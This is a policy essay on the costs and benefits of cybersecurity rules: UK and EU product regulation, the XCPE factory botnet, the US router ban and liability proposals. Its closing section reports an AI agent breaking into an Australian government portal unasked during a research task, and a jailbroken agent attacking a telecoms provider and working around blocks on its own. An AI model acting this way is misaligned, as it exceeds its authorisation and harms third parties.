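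The same appliance at the same price can be a good purchase for one firm and a bad one for another. One firm might require a second proof of identity at login, for example, or criminals might be exploiting a flaw in the model the other firm owns. Whether a measure is "no-regret" therefore depends on the setting, and anyone who calls replacing VPN appliances no-regret should be able to say for which firms, at what price and against what level of risk.

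Kucukkaya and colleagues also describe an older model, by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, which relates security spending to the probability of a loss. The appliance's price is one level of spending in that model. The next $5,000 might halve the remaining risk or barely change it, so a successful first purchase doesn't necessarily justify a second.

A firm can ignore displacement when deciding what to buy, because it saves the full $500,000 even if the gang it drives away then attacks a neighbour. A government can't ignore it. At a 3% chance, the firm saves $7,500 by spending $5,000, but if half of that damage moves to other firms, society saves only $3,750, which is less than the measure cost.

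The opposite can happen when an attack hurts outsiders. Suppose the firm runs a clinic, and each attack costs its patients another $500,000 in delayed treatment and stolen records. At a 1% chance of attack, with no displacement, the new appliance prevents $2,500 of expected loss to the clinic and $2,500 to its patients, and the total just covers the appliance's cost. But the clinic counts only its own $2,500, so it keeps the old appliance.

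### Why owners spend too little

The gap is much wider for household devices because so much of the harm falls on strangers. Over five years, the $1 improvement avoids one twentieth of a year of compromise on the average device. If a compromised device does $60 of harm a year, $54 of it to strangers, the improvement prevents $3 of harm, of which the owner's share is 30 cents. Ignoring displacement, society gains $2 on each device, but a well-informed and selfish buyer won't pay an extra dollar to save 30 cents.

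This is the externality problem, one of the main ideas in the economics of information security. Makers have little reason to add the protection, since they sell what buyers will pay for. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (Schöttle, Janetschek and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's summary that "neither the buyer nor the seller cares", and compares insecure devices to invisible pollution. The problem gets worse after the sale, because a washing machine can last more than 20 years and its maker earns nothing by writing security updates for a model it no longer sells.

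Some buyers care about security but can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the impact assessment for the UK's product rules, cites a survey of people who didn't count security among their four main considerations when buying a smart device, 72% of whom said they expected it to be built in already. Researchers who looked at 270 products found none that stated how long security updates would continue. If buyers can't see the difference, a maker that spends more on security can't charge more for it.

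One remedy is to regulate manufacturers. The think tank cep argues in its paper *Cyber Resilience Act* that uniform requirements would correct the false incentives by making manufacturers bear more of the cost of unsafe products. The argument is sound but limited, because an externality shows only that owners spend too little on security. A particular rule may still cost more than the harm it prevents, which is why governments publish impact assessments.

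### The UK product security regime

The UK regime took effect on 29 April 2024, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act Comes into Effect*. It covers consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, such as phones, cameras, televisions, toys and door locks. The UK government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Bill* states that the law binds importers and distributors as well as manufacturers. The regime has three security requirements.

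- Makers may not give every unit of a product the same default password.
- They must provide a way for people to report security flaws.
- They must publish the minimum period for which the product will receive security updates.

The last requirement only obliges a maker to announce how long it will support the product. It sets no minimum, so a maker can comply by announcing a short period.

The department put the cost at £212 million over ten years, with a range of £103 million to £599 million, in present values, which give less weight to later years. Nearly half of the central figure comes from unsold stock. The department assumed that shops would have to scrap 10% of the connected products on their shelves, losing £88 million in sales and paying another £8.7 million for disposal. It thought 10% was probably too high, since shops could sell the stock before the deadline. The security improvements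 account for only £30.4 million. Some of the cost data was very limited. Only two companies gave a yearly cost for banning default passwords, so the department used the average of its estimates for the other two requirements, £10,918 a year for each affected maker.

It estimated the benefit at £7.02 billion, leaving a net gain of £6.81 billion. It took the three million incidents of cyber fraud and computer misuse that a crime survey had found in England and Wales and divided them by the number of connected products, which gave each product a 4.4% chance of attack per year. It then assumed that a product meeting all three requirements would be 50% less likely to suffer a successful attack, with 20% and 80% as the pessimistic and optimistic values.

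That 50% is an estimate, not a measurement. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, told the department that there was "no quantifiable evidence" about crime specific to these devices. Many attacks are invisible to the owner, and a criminal who logs in with a default password looks just like the owner logging in. The NCSC still thought the department's estimates were reasonable. The department also cited a 2018 finding by the security company F-Secure that 87% of the threats it observed to such devices targeted weak passwords, unpatched flaws or both. This is useful evidence about what attackers try, but it doesn't show how much crime a measure would prevent, because a criminal who fails with a password may succeed with a flaw.

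A proper check would compare infection rates on products that meet the requirements with those on similar products that don't. The department had no such comparison. Its best evidence came from the consumer group Which?, whose tests found default passwords on 9.9% of 253 products. For the other 90%, the law changes only how the maker handles reports and what it tells buyers. But the department credited almost every new product with the full 50% improvement, because only 0.27% of products already met all three requirements. It acknowledged that the real improvement would depend on how secure the old product was.

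The arithmetic also seems to contain a mistake. The department expected compliant new products to accumulate about 840 million product-years of use by 2031. With a 4.4% chance of attack, a loss in about 53% of attacks and an average loss of £406, attacks on those products would cost about £8.0 billion. The department reports this figure as the benefit before discounting, but it doesn't include the 50% cut. Unless the published tables omit a step, the central benefit is twice what it should be.

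The table shows how the benefit changes as these problems are corrected one at a time. Each row includes the corrections above it. The measure pays for itself if the benefit exceeds its cost of £212 million.

| Correction | Benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| None (published central estimate) | £7.02 billion |
| Apply the 50% cut | £3.51 billion |
| Leave out cyber fraud, which is 69% of the incidents | £1.10 billion |
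| Credit only the products that had a default password | £109 million |
| Assume that half the prevented attacks happen anyway | £55 million |

The rule doesn't pay for itself in the last two rows, but those rows understate its benefit. They use the average chance of attack for products with default passwords, when criminals look for exactly those products. If such products are twice as likely as average to be attacked, the rule breaks even when no attacks are displaced. If half the attacks are displaced, they need to be four times as likely. Neither figure would be surprising. Reports of flaws must also do some good, because a maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

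The calculation also leaves out harm to strangers, and preventing that harm is the main reason to have the rule. The department listed preventing large DDoS attacks as a potential benefit but couldn't put a value on it. Only about £10 million a year of such benefits would close the gap in the fourth row, and £32 million a year would close the one in the last row.

The department's break-even analysis is more persuasive than its net benefit estimate because it doesn't require guessing how effective the rule will be. The department calculates that the rule would have to prevent 301,351 incidents over ten years to cover its direct costs. This seems to omit part of the £212 million; covering all of it at £406 per incident would require preventing about 522,000. Even the higher figure is only 52,000 incidents a year, or about 1.6% of the 3.4 million that the department estimates for the whole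 UK, and about 5% if fraud is excluded.

The benefit formula leaves out displacement, although the NCSC warned that attackers could turn to new techniques. The department expected wider benefits to grow "exponentially" as secure products spread, because attackers would have fewer targets. That may become true when insecure products are rare, but while millions remain in use, attackers can keep scanning for them. The rule also does nothing about equipment people already own, and the department notes that people often keep old products, sell them or give them to relatives.

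The estimates have also changed a great deal. The UK government's earlier *Secure by Design Consultation Stage Regulatory Impact Assessment* estimated that a compulsory security label would cost £1.2 million and have a net benefit of £361.9 million. The 2021 assessment estimated that a similar label would cost £142.5 million and gain £1,055 million. The two documents use different price years, but inflation doesn't explain a cost more than a hundred times as high.

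The UK rule probably does pay on crime alone, mainly because it is cheap, especially the password ban, and so doesn't have to prevent much crime to cover its cost. The published gain of £6.81 billion is not convincing evidence that it pays.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much more ambitious. It won final approval in October 2024 and will apply in full from December 2027, according to Schöttle and colleagues. It covers almost all hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks, including business products. Makers must design products securely, fix flaws, supply security updates and tell users how long support will last. They must also test each product or, for some critical types, have an independent body assess it. Finally, they must keep technical documents, attach a conformity mark, and report exploited flaws and serious incidents to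 the authorities.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimates compliance costs of up to €29 billion for the version that covers all hardware and software. Secure development accounts for about €13.1 billion. The Commission assumed that developing an average product costs €140,000, that building in security adds 30.5%, and that half of makers already do it. Testing accounts for as much as €8.1 billion. Documents and reporting account for €7.8 billion, based on a single survey estimate that the Commission couldn't verify.

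The €29 billion leaves out the time companies would spend learning the rules and the cost of informing users, because the Commission had no data on either. The Commission also assumed one product per software company, which is probably too low. More seriously, it couldn't separate one-off costs from yearly ones, so the total doesn't show what the Act would cost in a normal year.

The Commission assumed that the Act would shrink the "attack surface", the openings available to attackers, by 20 to 33%. For the upper figure, it assumed that half of makers would adopt secure development because of the Act, and that each would have 66% fewer critical flaws. For the lower figure, it multiplied the 33% by 62%, the share of incidents it assumed result from flaws in products.

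The 66% figure is at least measured. According to a study the Commission cites, Microsoft reduced the critical flaws in its products by that much after it introduced a secure development process in 2004. But Microsoft was a very rich software company trying to improve its reputation, and a maker of cheap cameras that has to satisfy an inspector may do less. The study also measured the fall in flaws, which is a poor substitute for the fall in compromised devices that the calculation requires. If a camera has three serious flaws and its maker removes two, the number of flaws falls by 67%, but a criminal who knows the third can still take over every camera.

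The 62% figure is also high. It comes from operators of essential services, but the Commission applied it to the whole economy. In Verizon's more recent data, attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a flaw. Using 31% instead reduces the lower estimate from 20% to about 10%, before accounting for any displacement.

The Commission expected the Act to save businesses roughly €180 billion to €290 billion a year in incident costs. If those savings are 20% and 33% of the total, incidents cost European businesses around €900 billion a year. It looks very much as if the benefit was calculated from total losses. The assessment opens with an estimate that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion in 2021. €900 billion is about a sixth of that, and more than 40 times the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Reported losses are far too low, particularly for ransomware, but only an extraordinary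 amount of unreported crime could close that gap.

Before publication, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, allowed the proposal to proceed but told officials to revise the report.

A break-even calculation is again more useful than the headline benefit. If the €29 billion is a yearly cost and the Act prevents 10% of the harm from incidents, that harm must be at least €290 billion a year for the Act to pay for itself. If half the prevented attacks are displaced to other targets, the harm must be at least €580 billion a year. If the €29 billion is a one-off cost that makers can spread over five years, the required harm falls to €58 billion a year without displacement and €116 billion with it. The Act may well pay for itself, but these figures don't show that it would in every plausible future.

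The same legal requirements could easily be no-regret for routers and a waste of money for connected lawnmowers. The Commission estimated that independent testing of a router costs €126,000, but that makers already bear 90% of this, leaving €12,600 extra. Testing connected garden equipment costs €25,000, of which makers already bear only 20%, leaving €20,000 extra. A router is also much more useful to criminals than a lawnmower, because it is always on and handles the whole household's traffic.

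## Finding the regrets hidden in a measure

A measure can prevent losses from crime that exceed its cost and still do damage that the calculation left out, usually because nobody could put a price on the damage or because it falls on people whose losses nobody counted. This damage is the measure's hidden regret. The table covers the main measures. One passes if its likely regret is small compared with the crime it prevents. It passes only with a redesign if a specific change would remove most of the regret, and it fails if the regret comes from the way the measure works. These verdicts are judgements, because there are few measurements of the regrets.

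| Measure | Likely regret | Design that reduces it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique passwords | Owners lose the password | A reset button on the device | Pass |
| Automatic updates | One channel reaches every device, and owners lose control of the software | Gradual release, well-guarded keys, a way for owners to unlock the device | Pass if redesigned |
| Minimum support periods | Higher prices, and working devices thrown away when support ends | Count from the last sale, and let others maintain the software afterwards | Pass if redesigned |
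| Forced replacement of unsupported edge devices | Cost to poor households, electronic waste | Start with the most exposed devices, and spread the cost | Pass if redesigned |
| Disconnection of infected customers | A household loses phone, work and medical services | Block the infected device's traffic, not the household | Pass if redesigned |
| Ban on a maker for proven misconduct | Owners are left with useless devices | Refunds from sellers | Pass |
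| Ban on makers by country | Fewer suppliers, and older models stay in use | None that keeps the ban's scope | Fail |
| Owner liability after an AI catastrophe | Little effect on crime, and penalties on owners who did nothing wrong | Liability for ordinary harm, limited to careless owners who can pay | Fail as proposed, pass if redesigned |

### Passwords, updates and support periods

Requiring unique passwords does the least harm, but a badly written rule can miss the least secure devices. Two-thirds of the devices infected in the Kimwolf botnet were Android TV boxes with no security or login built in, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Banning shared passwords does nothing for a device without a login, so the rule should also require a login on any device that accepts commands over a network.

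Automatic updates are riskier because of how they work. The device regularly contacts the maker's server, downloads any new software, checks the maker's digital signature to confirm where the software came from, and installs it. Anyone who controls both the server and the signing key can install whatever they like on every device at once. Criminals already disguise attacks as updates. The gang behind Bigpanzi, a botnet of about 170,000 Android TVs, spread its software partly through firmware updates that contained a backdoor, as Cybersecurity Help's *Bigpanzi cybercriminal syndicate infected at least 170,000 Android TVs with malware* reports. (Firmware is the basic software that runs a device, and a backdoor is a hidden way in.)

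An example with invented figures suggests that updates are still worth having. Suppose a maker has 10 million devices in use, and updates keep 100,000 of them out of criminal hands in an average year. If criminals captured the update channel and held every device for a month, they would gain about 830,000 device-years of control. Updates would reduce total criminal control as long as the chance of such a capture stayed below 12% a year. If each device did ten times as much harm in a mass takeover, the limit would fall to 1.2%. A serious maker should be able to stay below that by keeping the signing key offline and sending each update to a small group of devices first, though a maker of very cheap cameras may not.

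Owners can also lose the right to install their own software. To keep criminals out, makers often lock a device so that it accepts only software they have signed. When the maker stops issuing updates, the lock also keeps out volunteers who would have maintained the software, and the owner has to buy a new device. A switch that works only for somebody holding the device would let the owner remove the lock without helping remote criminals.

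Minimum support periods delay the end of support but don't prevent it. Makers will charge more to cover the extra years of updates, and some of the cheapest models will disappear, which is hardest on people who can't afford the others. Counting the period from the last sale rather than the launch protects people who buy an old model at a discount. Requiring makers to unlock devices when support ends would keep some working equipment from being thrown away.

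### Replacing unsupported edge devices

The United States is testing forced replacement on its own government. In February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires civilian federal agencies to remove edge devices that no longer receive security updates. The directive covers firewalls, routers, switches, wireless access points and similar equipment, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. It also applies to agencies' contracts for managed network hardware and hosted services, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*. The deadlines for listing, reporting and removing the devices are spread over 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable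 Edge Devices*, so the work should end in early 2028.

The directive binds nobody else, though CISA, the FBI and Britain's NCSC urge other organisations to follow it. Their fact sheet, *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (CISA, 2026), justifies replacement by the threat from foreign governments' hackers, who use an old device to reach the newer systems behind it. Ransomware gangs get in the same way, so replacing old devices also helps against crime, but the US government didn't adopt the measure for that reason alone.

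Finding the devices is a cost that is easy to leave out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 22 agencies against an older rule that required an inventory of connected equipment by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, 15 agencies had an inventory and only seven fully met the requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026). The housing department's new system found more than 160 connected devices that its old one had missed. The search can also cause outages. NASA officials warned that some scanning tools can disrupt sensitive systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026).

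Another regret is spending money on devices that pose little danger. A replacement order could avoid this by ranking old firewalls much as a second CISA directive, from June 2026, ranks software flaws. The directive uses four criteria: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether the flaw gives them control, and whether they already exploit it. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed fixing that fast and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. For devices that have to wait, the fact sheet recommends installing the last software version the maker supported, which closes every flaw the maker had fixed by then.

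Given that ranking, forced replacement looks sensible for large organisations. With two years' notice, they can also budget for it. By contrast, CISA's 2025 emergency order, *ED 25-03 Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise Cisco Devices*, told agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls while an attack was under way.

By contrast, a family that has to buy a $60 router gets almost nothing for its money, because most of the harm from the old one fell on strangers. For a poor family, the order works like a tax to protect other people's websites. An internet provider could spread the cost instead. If it has a million customers and 100,000 of them have unsupported routers, replacing them all costs $6 million, or 50 cents a month from every customer for a year. The provider should also collect the old routers for recycling, which limits waste and stops people from passing vulnerable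 routers on to relatives.

### XCPE, the botnet that came from the factory

Every duty on owners assumes that the device was sound when they bought it. On 2 November 2026, Google and its partners announced that they had shut down the servers behind XCPE, a botnet for which that assumption was false. It had more than 1.3 million devices in over 200 countries, according to PR Newswire's *Industry Takedown of Botnet Hidden in More Than 1.3 Million TV Set-Top* (2026). Most were Android TV boxes, but others were karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote medical care. Google's researchers concluded with high confidence that Videostrong Technology, a company in Shenzhen that makes Android hardware for other brands, was responsible. They found the malicious software in many models over several years and ruled out an accident or a single rogue employee.

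Videostrong's boxes had Google's certification, which requires a maker to pass security tests. The company passed the tests by disguising its code and loading the malicious part only after the box first started up, according to Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026). The software then switched off Google Play Protect, which checks Android apps for malware, and waited for instructions. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who used the boxes to fake advertising views, run residential proxies and install more malware. The operators could also take live screenshots, enter keystrokes and steal account details. Deleting the software didn't work because it reinstalled itself from protected storage on the box at the next restart, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026).

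No duty on owners would have prevented this, since neither a strong password nor closed remote access stops software that is already inside the box. Even careful shopping could fail, because XCPE's victims had bought certified boxes. That was the obvious precaution after BADBOX 2.0, an earlier botnet that had infected more than 10 million uncertified devices, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* reports that Synthient, one of the companies that investigated, now advises owners to throw the boxes away and change their Wi-Fi passwords. If a box costs $50, that is $65 million worth of equipment. The shops and importers that sold the boxes should refund the owners, since few will recover anything from a company in Shenzhen.

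Companies further along the chain had trouble detecting the fraud too. Oxylabs, a proxy company whose software was on some of the boxes, told KrebsOnSecurity that its system requires a signal that the owner has consented, and that a developer had faked those signals. Oxylabs had a signed contract with the supplier involved and had seen the consent screen. It has an interest in appearing to have been deceived, but its account suggests that signing a contract and viewing the consent screen are poor safeguards.

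Google could put pressure on Videostrong that no box owner could, because a maker needs Google's certification to sell boxes with Google's apps. Google banned Videostrong and any future subsidiaries from making certified devices, and it tightened its tests. It also took legal action against the servers that criminals used to control the malware. Those criminals had infected other devices by other routes, and Google estimates that they lost access to at least 10 million more devices as a result.

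The ban will probably have a longer effect than the server shutdown, because criminals can replace servers. Before the July action against NetNut, Google had seen proxy operators buy capacity from competitors when their own botnets shrank. It expects something similar now, and calls the illicit market "resilient" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*. A banned maker finds it harder to recover because it has lost its place in the market for certified boxes.

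There are two reasons for caution. iTnews' *Chinese Videostrong botnet hit Android TV boxes in Australia* reports that Google believes Videostrong reworked its malware in late 2024, possibly in response to action against an earlier botnet. So a dishonest maker may respond to pressure by hiding its malware better. And the threat of losing certification doesn't affect makers that never had it. Only shops, online marketplaces and importers can keep those makers off the market. XCPE is good evidence that somebody who controls what a maker needs can punish it severely. It will take a year or more to find out whether fewer infected boxes reach homes as a result.

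The case also bears on whether internet providers should disconnect infected customers. A provider usually can't tell whether traffic from a household's address comes from the TV box or a laptop. Cutting the connection stops the box, but in a household that has done nothing wrong, it may also stop a parent from working, a child from doing homework and a patient from using one of those medical devices. Plume, which sells network software to internet providers and took part in the takedown, said in the partners' announcement that customers "should not be expected to detect" such threats.

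A better rule would have the provider warn the customer and block traffic to the botnet's known control servers. If the provider manages the home router, it can isolate just the infected device. Full disconnection should be a last resort during a serious attack, and emergency calls should keep working. Blocking could also lead to regret, because a provider that can block botnet servers can block other things. A court or public agency should therefore oversee the list of blocked servers.

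### The US restriction on foreign-made routers

Google banned one company after examining its products, but the US government has restricted routers much more broadly. On 23 March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve new routers before they can be sold in the US, stopped approving consumer routers produced in any foreign country, including allies. "Production" includes design and development as well as assembly. Makers can apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval lasting up to 18 months.

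The government's main security argument is that hackers have used foreign-made routers to attack Americans, including in the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon operations against communications, energy and water systems. But nearly all consumer routers come from abroad (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers*, 2026), so nearly all hijacked routers would be foreign even if where a router was made had no effect on its security. To show that origin matters, the government would need to compare infection rates for American and foreign routers of similar age and price, but the determination published by the FCC (2026) contains no such comparison.

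The application for an exemption has the same weakness. A maker must disclose its owners, its suppliers and where each component comes from, and present a plan with deadlines for moving production to the United States. The published list of required information includes who is responsible for software updates, but not how long the updates will continue or whether every router has its own password. Officials may request more, but a maker could provide everything on the list and still sell a router that is easy to hijack.

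The restriction could also have made existing routers less secure, because without an exception, makers could not have sent software updates to foreign models already in use. The FCC issued a waiver until at least March 2027 (Mondaq, *FCC Expands "Covered List" To Include Foreign-Manufactured Consumer Routers*) and has since extended it to at least January 2029 (Mondaq, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Routers To The Covered List*). If the waiver lapses, government action could cut off updates to millions of routers that are still supported. Shops can still sell models that were already approved, according to an FCC announcement, so the restriction applies to new models, some of which would have been more secure than the ones they replaced.

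Since then the government has made exceptions. Netgear and Adtran received the first router approvals in April, when makers were saying they were unlikely to move production to the United States soon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Announces First Conditional Approvals After 'Router Ban' Rollout* (2026). ASUS received one in September that runs to March 2028, while TP-Link still had none, as Oberoi reported in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (2026). In October the FCC allowed internet providers in two trade associations to modify foreign-made routers for a year, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*. Zyxel and EnGenius received approvals in November.

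The FCC also had to correct a similar ban on foreign drones. It narrowed the ban within two weeks because it was too broad, and later exempted toy drones (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

XCPE does show that the fear of factory-installed backdoors is reasonable. But Google dealt with it by naming the company responsible, which leaves honest makers in the same country free to compete. The US government also wants to avoid depending on foreign suppliers during a conflict. That may justify the restriction on defence grounds, but someone who doubts the defence argument has no reason to accept the restriction, because it fails as a crime measure.

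### What should trigger an owner's liability

Buterin's proposed liability for equipment owners would not work as a measure against cybercrime because it applies only if an AI catastrophe occurs. A company whose neglected firewall let criminals spread ransomware to its customers would owe nothing under it.

The penalty is also a weak incentive for anyone who thinks such a catastrophe unlikely. Suppose a company has $10 million in assets, the most a court could collect, and believes there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that an AI will use its equipment in a catastrophe. Its expected penalty is $100 a year. Replacing its VPN appliance for $5,000 a year might halve the risk, which would reduce the expected penalty by $50 a year. To justify the purchase on these grounds, the company would have to put the chance at 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. That is the chance of a catastrophe involving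 its own equipment, which is much smaller than the chance of one happening somewhere.

The proposal also conflicts with Buterin's reason for it, which was to find parties who could afford to pay. A cloud company fits that description, but a family with a $30 camera doesn't, and neither does the owner of an XCPE box, who could be liable for a backdoor that Google's tests had missed.

A version that passes would start with ordinary harm, so the case for it wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI. The clinic in the previous section kept its old VPN appliance because half of the expected loss from an attack fell on its patients. If the clinic had to compensate them, it would count the whole loss, and the new appliance would only just pay for itself at a 1% yearly chance of attack.

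It would also need a standard of reasonable care, so that an owner who took sensible precautions isn't liable when an attack succeeds anyway. This strengthens the incentive to take precautions. At a 1% chance of attack, replacing the appliance would free the clinic from all liability to its patients, worth $5,000 a year, and save it $2,500 in expected losses of its own. But the clinic would now replace the appliance at any chance of attack above 0.67%, although society gains only above 1%. A court that sets the standard too high will therefore make owners waste money.

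A rule that every flaw must be fixed at once would make nearly every organisation legally negligent. Organisations leave most of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities at least partly unfixed, and most of the federal agencies GAO checked didn't have a proper inventory. A rule based on CISA's four questions would be better, because it would require quick fixes only for the few flaws that attackers can easily use.

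Finally, the defendants must be able to pay, so liability should cover only organisations above a certain size, with compulsory insurance if necessary, and not households. Lawsuits also wouldn't work well for household devices, because if a hijacked camera does $20 of harm a year to dozens of victims, none of them will hire a lawyer. Liability for insecure cameras should fall on the maker or importer, perhaps as a fixed fine for each device.

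Buterin could fairly reply that he wasn't trying to prevent ordinary crime. His rule needs no inspectors and leads to no lawsuits unless the catastrophe happens, so it costs very little if there is no catastrophe. Large companies also don't ignore rare dangers that could bankrupt them. Their insurers and lenders might demand better security now, and that security would stop ordinary criminals too. If people came to think an AI catastrophe more likely, the incentive would grow without any new law. The rule also lists no precautions that could go out of date, which matters to Buterin, who criticised a Californian AI bill for fitting the present situation too closely.

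This is a good defence of the proposal as a low-regret measure, but the rule isn't no-regret, because its benefits still depend on how seriously owners and insurers take the danger. Insurers may exclude a loss too large for them to pay. An incentive that grows as people become more alarmed may also come too late, since federal agencies need two years to replace their old firewalls. But a legislature could get owners to start earlier by adding Buterin's rule to liability for ordinary harm.

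### Protection that raises later risk

In 2015 Lisa Dilling and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research published a warning about no-regret climate policies. They reviewed more than 150 publications on adaptation, according to *Adaptation Policy* (2015), a blog post from CIRES, a research institute at the same university. Many policies protected people from the weather they already faced, but some made them more vulnerable in other ways. Flood defences encouraged more people to live on flood plains, so a breach would be more catastrophic. In Ghana, workers whose farming and fishing were at risk from climate change also began producing charcoal, which degraded the forest and left their communities in greater danger. Dilling and her colleagues concluded that planners should judge each policy as part of a connected system.

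Automatic updates are the hardening measure most like a flood wall, because they prevent many small infections and people then rely on them. A hospital that trusts its equipment to stay secure may connect more of it to the internet and stop practising how to work without it. If an attacker then takes over the update channel, more devices fail at once, and the hospital depends on them more. The analogy is a reason to keep backup procedures even when infections are falling, though it doesn't prove that such a failure will happen.

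Bans that leave fewer suppliers could have a similar effect, because a flaw in one popular router would then affect a larger share of homes. Strict rules on support and testing could have this effect too, if only the biggest makers can afford to comply. Locking devices to the maker's software is closer to the charcoal case. It solves today's problem by weakening the ability of owners and volunteers to repair equipment the maker has abandoned, which people will need later.

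Unique passwords carry very little of this risk, because a criminal who learns one of them gets into one device. The danger comes from measures that make many devices fail together. A regulator could require each maker to report how many devices a single signing key controls, and set tougher security rules for the key as that number grows.

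## Estimating what the same measures add against AI agents

The calculations so far have set the AI benefit to zero. Only protection against rogue AI agents, which act without the authorisation of the people responsible for them, can add to it, because AI-assisted crime is already counted as crime. News reports often mix up rogue agents and AI-assisted crime.

Two cases from 2026 show the difference. In November, security researchers at Malbear Labs described an AI agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations it hosted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. The agent did most of the work, but this was still crime, because a person chose the target, put three machines off limits and checked in with messages such as "Go on". In June, by contrast, somebody at OpenAI asked an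 agent to research medical spending, and it broke into an Australian government portal to get the data, although nobody had told it to break into anything, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

An attack can be fully automated and still count as crime. In mid-November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that found software flaws and worked out how to exploit them with no human involved, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). The attack was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, and it targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. It counts as crime because criminals built the agents to carry it out.

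### Why cheaper attacks make hardening worth more

A unique password stops an agent that tries the default one, just as it stops a person. The agent in the telecoms case relied heavily on old weaknesses that had been left unfixed. It got in through a flaw that the maker fixed in August, then used two others that had been publicly known for years. It also reported reaching millions of patient records through a database that still had its default login, though the researchers' account doesn't show that they checked this with the victims.

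Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why protection of this kind should become more valuable. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. A UK government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Yet most trailing-edge organizations get through a typical year without a serious attack. Murphy and Stone attribute this mainly to a shortage of attackers, since a break-in takes skilled people at several stages and there are far fewer of them than there are vulnerable firms.

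They argue that AI removes this protection in three ways. Agents can do work that used to need a skilled person, people without those skills can launch attacks, and investigators lose clues that point to a culprit, such as working hours and reused code. They base this forecast on economic reasoning and don't estimate how many more attacks a given firm should expect.

The VPN appliance in the earlier example cost $5,000 a year and halved the chance of a $500,000 loss, but it wasn't worth buying at a 1% yearly chance of attack. If cheaper attacks raise that chance to 4%, the appliance saves an average of $10,000 a year and the firm should buy it. But if attackers with AI get past it so often that it prevents only a fifth of the losses, the saving falls to $4,000 and the appliance is no longer worth its cost.

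Cheap attacks may also reduce displacement between firms while increasing it within a firm. When a gang has time for only ten victims a month, a firm that keeps it out diverts it to another. A gang whose agents can try every firm on the internet would have attacked that other firm anyway, so protecting the first does not shift the harm. But an agent can also keep looking for a second way into the same firm at almost no cost. In the telecoms case, the agent changed its approach without asking its operator when security software blocked it. Closing one of several openings in a network may therefore achieve less against an agent than against a gang short of time.

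Speed matters as well as price. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread malicious software to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released the fix two months earlier. Owners now have much less time. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from about ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a fix. Criminals never use most published flaws, so the typical unpatched device isn't in danger within three hours. Still, nobody can install fixes that quickly by hand, which makes automatic updates more valuable. The shorter gap also makes automatic updates harder to run safely, because a maker that first tries each update on a small group of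 devices leaves all the others exposed during the trial.

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, is less sure that attackers will gain overall. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. AI may find flaws faster than defenders can fix them, but it can also clean up old code, install updates and check networks for weaknesses. Defenders can also slow an attack, for instance by requiring a person to confirm before anyone deletes or encrypts critical files. Lohn thinks that whether new attackers benefit depends largely on whether AI strengthens defences enough to make their tools less effective.

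That makes hardening the central issue, although Lohn means AI-assisted work across whole networks, and a ban on default passwords is a small part of that. Murphy and Stone would reply that many firms won't do the work. Lohn partly agrees, since one of his worries is that defenders will get the same advances as attackers but fail to use them. Household equipment is even less likely to benefit. Healey expects AI defences to help mainly the best-funded organisations and the customers of big platforms, and notes that home routers and smart appliances usually fall outside company defences. Those devices will get little protection beyond what their makers build in.

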